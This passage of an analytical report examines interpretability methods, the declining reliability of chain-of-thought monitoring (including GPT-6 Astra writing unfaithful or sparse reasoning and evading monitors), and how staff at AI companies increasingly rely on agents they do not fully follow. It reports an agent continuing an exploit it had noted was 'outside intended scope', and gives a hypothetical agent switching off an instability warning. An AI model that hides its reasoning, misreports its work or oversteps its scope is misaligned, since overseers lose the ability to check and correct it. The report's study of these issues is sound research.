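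In the same essay, Pachocki strongly expects, based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If development stays on its current path, he writes, the next few years will probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones. This forecast is compatible with being surprised by individual runs, because the broad effect of more computing power could be regular even if its effect on a particular ability is not, just as a model's average error is easier to predict than its score on a test. However, outsiders can't see the internal results, and a company that needs investment has an interest in forecasting rapid progress. The company's admission that it doesn't understand its results deserves more weight than the forecast, because it has no similar incentive to make that admission.

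### Tracing a model's computation

If developers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from the outside, they might do better by studying its internal workings. A program can record the output of every artificial neuron, the network's basic computing unit, as the model processes a prompt. But these recordings are hard to interpret because most neurons have several unrelated functions. One common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

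Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way round this that they developed at Anthropic. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the original's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

(original output − reconstructed output)² + *λ* × penalty for active features

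A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital city.

They then trace how the features affect one another on a particular prompt. The contribution of one feature to another is

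activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

so a feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 contributes 0.6. Adding up these contributions gives the total input to each feature, and following the large ones backwards from the answer gives a map of the computation. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers delete the less important ones. Typically this removes nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the behaviour that the map explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

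In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. The map showed a direct association between the two cities, which the model could have memorised, but it also showed a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To check this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones. The model then answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the Texas step was real, because the map had implied that the answer would change in this way.

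Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and even their successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, so the figure isn't the share of the model's behaviour that they can explain. The maps also leave out an important part of the computation. They show what information the model carried over from earlier words, but not why it drew on those words rather than others.

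Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest set of features for the neurons of a small 18-layer model, and the most likely next fragment of text stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. But two networks can produce the same answer in different ways, so matching outputs don't prove that the features correctly explain how the original model works.

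Developers have kept investing in this research. Google DeepMind released a large set of free interpretability tools in December 2025, and VandeHei and Allen report that every frontier company now has a team trying to work out what its models are doing. They quote Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in alignment methods, as writing in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. Pachocki wrote that month that researchers can discover small mechanisms in a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but that there is still no description of its overall action that people can fully understand.

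### Reading the chain of thought

For the past few years, developers have had an easier source of explanations, because anyone with access can read a reasoning model's chain of thought. VandeHei and Allen report that after the Hugging Face break-in, investigators found that one agent had written that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue. This showed more clearly than its actions alone that the agent had not misunderstood.

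OpenAI's main way of checking how alignment generalises is to read the model's chain of thought. Pachocki explains that the company rewards the results of the reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of the text. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, largely to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

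*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out the conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect the computation the model performed. A monitor, usually another AI model, must be better at catching harmful behaviour when it reads the reasoning than when it sees only the model's actions.

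Pachocki says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is steadily diminishing, and he gives three reasons:

- Models now work in more complicated settings, where their reasoning is mixed up with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
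- Models have become much more capable without any written reasoning, thanks to improvements in the first stage of training.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, support the second and third reasons. In some tests, Astra did a task and another model used Astra's chain of thought to try to work out how it had done it, for example whether a hint had influenced the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much the chain of thought revealed compared with earlier models, mostly because Astra wrote less and often left out the relevant evidence. Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning, and it had more control over its written reasoning when it used it.

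In a few tests, Astra's chains of thought remained less informative even when they were long. The hint changed Astra's answers, but Astra's stated reasons seemed unrelated to it. This is worse than giving no reasons, which a reader can notice, because the reader may believe the false ones.

Other models have the same fault. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to reasoning models that anyone can download. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Reading the reasoning still helped. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor that saw only the final answer would have missed it. One possible cause, which the paper cites from Boppana and colleagues (2026), is that a model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning.

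The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites another study in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. This correlation can't show whether greater ability is the cause, because companies also change how they train and design their models between generations.

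OpenAI discovered through testing that Astra had gained a lot of control over its chain of thought, and it doesn't yet know why. Unlike in earlier models, the control grew especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the network's design did not cause it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputes press reports suggesting that Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it do more work before writing anything, and says that it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

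There are reasons not to read too much into these results. Much of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in alignment tests it respected safety and security limits more often than its predecessor. But a low count of bad behaviour is less reassuring if monitors become less able to detect it. The weight such results should carry in a safety verdict depends partly on whether the tests could have detected the failures that matter.

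Pachocki thinks the problem may be fixable, perhaps by combining chains of thought with monitors that read the network's internal activity. He and his colleagues also deserve some credit for foresight. In mid-2025 he co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A little over a year later, his company's own tests showed it weakening. The warning did not depend on a complete explanation of any model. But "fragile" gives no probability or date, so it is little help in judging how well calibrated the authors were.

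### The comparison with biology

It may be unfair to expect complete explanations from such a young field. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time, and point out that descriptive work has led to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology. AI researchers can study their subject much more closely than neuroscientists, who can record only a tiny share of the cells in a living human brain and can't make it repeat the same moment. With access to the weights, an AI researcher can record every number in the network, run the same prompt a thousand times and change one feature while leaving everything else alone.

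The Dallas experiment is good evidence that neural networks can be explained in principle. It would be impossible in a human brain, and there is no obvious reason why better tools couldn't extend such experiments to more prompts and larger models. It also shows that partial explanations can be useful, since researchers who find the mechanism behind one failure may be able to fix it without understanding the rest of the network.

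Developers have always had access to every number in their models, but they lack a usable explanation. Safety also often depends on showing that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs because each one shows that a mechanism operates in a particular case. The Texas features show that the model can reason in two steps. However many similar discoveries researchers make, the model could still have an undiscovered mechanism for misleading its testers.

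Biologists have also had much more time to study their subjects. The human heart works as it did when William Harvey described how blood circulates in 1628, so anatomists could build on his account for centuries. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been out for five months when Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it, and Anthropic has since released several generations of more capable models. Some of the findings may well apply to the newer models, but researchers have to check each one separately, and a company can release the next before they finish.

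## Observations inside AI companies: what staff still do and follow

Developers who hand work to AI mainly risk losing their knowledge of the code and experiments behind each model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures on how their staff now work, but nearly all of these measure how much AI does and provide little information about how much of that work anyone still follows.

### How much work staff hand to AI

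In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counted only lines it could trace to Claude, and its tracing has gaps, so the true share may be higher.

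The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But the quantity still affects how much of the code engineers can understand. An engineer who used to spend two hours a day reading new code would need sixteen hours to read eight times as much at the same pace.

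In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" about 26% of its research and development. According to Bodkin and colleagues, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

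The same measure was below 1% in February. The method alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, so any bias the two models share would go uncorrected.

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output per month in June 2026 as in November 2025. Nobody could read all of that output, though much of it is probably intermediate work that doesn't need to be read.

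OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a second report published in November, says that agents now complete, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that researchers had delegated these tasks. People tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate across all research tasks of that length would probably be lower. The figure could also stay flat while agents improved, if researchers gave them harder tasks as a result.

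AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Researchers learn how models develop partly by watching training runs, so if they leave this work to agents, they may lose some of the experience that good capability forecasts depend on.

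### When people step in

OpenAI also reported in September that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. People still set research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

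These decisions matter most, but the people making them need good information. A researcher who chooses between two results based on an agent's summaries may have little idea whether either result is sound. Delegation can also improve researchers' judgement by letting them run more experiments and so get more practice and feedback, provided that agents report the outcomes correctly. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company's computing power had also grown.

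At Anthropic, staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they used to. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about a quarter six months earlier. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic concludes that Claude's code works.

This measure can also rise because engineers check less carefully and so make fewer corrections. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 40 of 100 sessions. If engineers notice three-quarters of the mistakes, they make 30 corrections. If they later notice only a quarter, they make 10, even though Claude is no better than before. The judge may catch some of what they miss, but a flaw that neither notices counts as a success. Most of a rise this large is probably real improvement, but the figures don't show how much. Bodkin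 and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest thing to a measure of understanding that either company publishes, but they similarly complain that someone can intervene because they understood the code or merely because the output looked wrong.

Automated systems also select which of the agents' actions people see. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest priority, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. This may be a sensible use of the reviewers' scarce time, but they will learn mainly about the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor already recognises.

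### The test of Claude's next steps

Since people still choose the direction of most investigations, Anthropic tested whether Claude could also do this. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model tested saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

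Anthropic's best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But when Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Selection alone can produce a gap like this. Two equally good researchers, Ana and Ben, might each pick a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other. Ben would then do better than Ana in 70% of the cases where she picked badly, and in none of the cases where she picked well. We can't infer from either result which of them is the better researcher.

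To estimate how Claude would do in ordinary work, we would need to know how often researchers go astray, and Anthropic doesn't say. If every moment resembled one of the two sets, and a share *w* resembled the detours, Claude's overall win rate would be

0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

If researchers were on a detour at one moment in five, that comes to 29%. Claude would reach 50% only if they were on a detour about 68% of the time. Even this calculation relies too heavily on the data, because the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out, while nobody had tried Claude's. Hindsight probably helped Claude on the detours and hurt it on the strong moves.

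Anthropic says the 64% is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgement, and it uses the test mainly to compare models with one another. The test is reasonable for that purpose, though the improvement from 51% to 64% is only about 17 of the 129 moments. To measure how much researchers' judgement still adds, Anthropic would have to pick moments at random and try both suggestions.

### What staff say about their own work

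In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant, and because research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them.

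Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about ten times the productivity uplift it observed, or around 40-fold if the poll is right. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about fivefold instead. If so, a real fourfold gain should already have sped up progress considerably. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

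Some staff provide more direct evidence by describing their own loss of understanding. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another wrote that on good days nothing they did seemed to matter, but on days when everything broke, they realised they had "no idea" what they had "been up to anymore". If this is typical, people may not notice that they have lost track of their work until something goes wrong, when they most need to understand the system.

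In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes that people are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research driven by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also quote another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another has produced. He thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Selsam does not think AI has taken over everything. He lists designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, and deciding what to scale up, among the remaining bottlenecks.

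These remarks deserve some weight because both companies sell AI and none of these people had an obvious reason to make themselves look less competent. But Anthropic chose which employees to quote, Bodkin and colleagues were looking for evidence of a problem, and Selsam was writing a warning about AI. The quotations show that some people at both companies have had this experience, but not how common it is.

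In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. Staff reported taking on a wider range of work, but some feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's output. The study relied on what staff said about their skills and did not test those skills.

Staff also seem to be asking one another for help less often. An Anthropic employee said that work used to depend on small favours from colleagues, such as fixing a script, and that these requests now go to Claude. At OpenAI, posts to one of the main technical support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers who need help with their experiments. OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents have relieved a bottleneck, and they probably have. But someone who fixes a colleague's script also learns what that colleague is working on. The physicists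 in Hardwig's example could rely on results they didn't understand because some other physicist did. If staff talk less about their work, they may find it harder to know which colleague understands a given result.

### Who still reads the code

The most detailed evidence on code review comes from outside the frontier companies. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, per engineer. The company reached this target, but only in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Review changed a great deal along the way:

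| Type of review | Share of pull requests at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 at the start, there were 310 at the end. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so the number without a human comment rose from about 61 to about 245. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

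He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments, so greater trust in AI-written code was not making reviewers less careful with it. This supports the argument by Bodkin and colleagues that volume overwhelms reviewers before difficulty does.

This doesn't seem to have harmed the company, at least in the short term. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and programmers who had merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence here that less human reading does little harm. But programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss later incidents and code that becomes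 hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Reviewers who approve code without comment may still have read every line, so the study shows that they gave less visible attention to the code, but not how much understanding was lost.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code by then, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over more code. Frontier companies may review their code either more or less carefully than volunteers do.

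People who review code often rely on AI to explain it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A good explanation could help reviewers understand more than they would alone, but they could also believe a plausible explanation that is wrong and become confident in a mistaken view.

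Human reviewers miss some bugs. Anthropic worked out that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past incidents on claude.ai. A company that replaced some human reading with automated review might therefore end up with fewer bugs but less understanding of its code.

Companies measure output and delegation far more often than how well their staff understand the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 26% figure, covers the share of research done by AI, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. Bodkin and colleagues found that no frontier company had published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce, and proposed audits that would provide one. The testimony and the volume of code make a loss of understanding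 at the frontier companies likely, but without such results nobody outside them can say how large it is.

### The compiler analogy

Even a large loss might not matter much if agents are like compilers. On this view, an engineer who directs agents in English has moved up one more level of abstraction and can safely forget the level below, as programmers did when they stopped writing assembly.

Compilers follow a language standard that sets out what a valid program should do, so if the compiled version does something else, anyone can show that the compiler is wrong. A request to an AI agent to "make the training run more stable" has no such standard. The agent might reduce the step size, throw away difficult data or switch off the warning that reported the instability. Programmers can learn what their program does by reading the source without looking at the compiled code, but an engineer can't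 learn what the agent's code does from the English request alone, because the agent made many of the decisions while writing it.

People can also inspect a compiler and trace an error to the rule that caused it. In 2011, University of Utah researchers reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. Compilers are therefore less reliable than the analogy assumes, but the researchers could find the errors automatically because different compilers should produce programs that behave the same way. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built a C compiler, CompCert, with a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Nobody can write a comparable proof for an agent that works from English instructions, because nobody has defined what a correct translation would be.

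Defenders of the analogy reasonably reply to the point about inspection that people can read, run and test an agent's code even if the agent itself is opaque, and that companies have never been able to inspect their programmers' brains either. A closer comparison is perhaps with a manager who relies on a team's code without reading it. This usually works, partly because somebody on the team wrote each piece and can explain it. If one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, there may be no such person. The manager can ask the agent, but models' explanations sometimes have little to do with what they did.

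The analogy works best when tests can serve as a specification. With each new model, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must pass the same correctness checks. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. If the checks are thorough, an engineer can accept that result without following every change. The analogy is much weaker for deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion or whether a safety method will work on the next model, because no standard defines the right answer. Even when Anthropic let agents design their own experiments on an open safety problem, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Developers' forecasts and safety assessments rest largely on conclusions that have no defined right answer.

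## Controlled experiments on AI assistance, skill and self-knowledge

Staff at AI companies who feel they have lost track of their work may be right, but AI may not be the reason. Company growth, more complicated projects and moves between teams could all have the same effect. Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from these changes, and a few have tested whether people learn less when AI helps them and whether they can tell how much it helps.

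### Learning something new with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, reports the experiment closest to the concern about developers. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that handle several jobs at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution on request.

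Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It focused on finding bugs, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio, because people need these skills to check AI-written code. Anthropic had told participants to expect a quiz but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. Anthropic describes this as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the study had so few participants that a rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

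The gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task, and Anthropic suspects they learned to debug by fixing those errors. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skill comes from practice with quick feedback, since an assistant that prevents errors also removes some of the feedback.

Anthropic also went through screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant:

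| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
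| Relied on AI to find and fix problems | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The results don't establish that people can use AI safely as long as they ask it to explain things. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions.

A larger set of experiments shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to people recruited online. In their second experiment, 585 participants worked through 11 problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers, then did three more without it. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%.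 People who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89%, 12 percentage points more than the control group. If they didn't use the assistant, it can't explain their advantage, which must come from existing differences between participants or from chance. The same is probably true of some of the differences in Anthropic's table.

The overall effect of AI was also much smaller in that experiment than in the first, where the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 73%. There, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers, so the rule removed about 25% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. When the researchers instead screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available, the gap fell from 16 percentage points to 6.

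AI can also help people learn. In another randomised experiment, students who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI than students who had studied without it. They used it most often to explain concepts. The safest interpretation of all these results is that AI reduces learning when it does the part of the work people would have learned from.

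Anthropic's trial lasted little more than an hour, and the company says it doesn't know whether a quiz taken minutes after a task predicts lasting skill. The programmers who learned Trio without AI may have forgotten it within a month, and those who used AI may have learned it after needing it a few times. A senior researcher also knows far more than these participants did, and probably has a better idea of what to ask an AI assistant.

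But senior researchers are learners too when an agent writes code for them, because however experienced they are, they start out knowing nothing about that particular program. Participants in the trial also worked with a chat assistant one question at a time, whereas today's agents can complete a whole task while the person does something else, which leaves even less opportunity to learn by accident. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that developers will understand code they delegate less well than code they write themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether their general judgement declines over the years.

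People do seem to notice when such work is less their own. In the experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), programming students with ChatGPT regarded an average of 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% for students without AI. The staff who admit to losing track of their projects may therefore be describing something real, though how much people feel they own their work doesn't measure how well they understand it.

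### Losing a skill already learned

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes novices who never become skilled from experts who get worse because they stop practising. The second problem, deskilling, is the greater danger for senior staff. Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

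Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the change. In the three months after it, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

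This was an observational study, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. According to The Hospitalist, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not once the centres had it, so doctors can't have caused the fall by saving AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced. The fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but rates that are high partly by luck tend to fall anyway.

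*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. Several of the less experienced doctors with low detection rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

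Both studies' findings may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their performance without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people might become less attentive while they have AI to rely on and recover once it is gone. If so, the problem is more a habit than a lost skill. The Norwegian doctors also had less benefit to lose, because AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection rate and they may have paid it little attention.

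Neither study lasted long enough, or involved enough doctors, to settle the matter. Even a temporary effect would be a problem for developers, since they have no plans to stop using AI. They could regain their attention when they needed it, but they might still not understand code they had never read.

There is some evidence that the best people are less affected. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), another observational study, uses the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly, but those on the rosters of two elite contests did not. The paper attributes this to the contests requiring people to perform without AI, which selects those who use it to support their practice. Frontier companies also hire selectively, but a hiring test can't show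 whether someone will still practise after several years of handing work to agents.

### How much people think AI helps

METR's 2025 trial suggests that people may not know how much they gain from using AI, which would make it harder to weigh that gain against any loss of skill. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large and mature, averaging more than a million lines of code.

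The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Every programmer did some tasks of each kind, so differences in ability between programmers could not explain the result. METR also told outside experts how the trial worked, asked them to predict the outcome and offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy.

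| Source of the estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, forecast | −24% |
| The programmers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown were 2%, the programmers' belief after the trial would be wrong by 22 percentage points. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier companies, made less accurate forecasts than the programmers.

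The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. The measured result also relies on times they reported themselves. But they couldn't estimate the difference AI made, and they had little chance to learn it, because they did each task only once, either with AI or without, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Researchers at a frontier company have the same problem when they estimate how much AI accelerates their work.

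The slowdown result is now dated, since most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned that it might not apply to smaller or less familiar projects, or to better models. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with 57 programmers, including ten from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

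METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up by more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the study. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

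For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and the other eight to nine hours each, saving 24% of the total time. If the programmer withholds those first two tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Time spent on tasks also became harder to measure, because people who use agents often work on something else while they wait. METR concluded that its new data was only very weak evidence of how much AI helped, and it began to redesign the study. As developers depend more on AI, it becomes harder to find a comparison group for measuring its effect on them.

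Some selection also affected the original trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Leaving out such tasks could make the measured benefit too small, but it doesn't explain why the programmers' forecasts were wrong, because they made the forecasts for the same tasks they then did. The gap between belief and measurement is therefore the more lasting finding, although it comes from only 16 people.

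People don't always overestimate the benefit. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial in which programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without one. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), participants in that trial estimated their gain at only about 35%. In both trials people believed that AI had helped them moderately, although it had helped them a great deal in this one and slowed them down in the other. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore wouldn't correct such estimates.

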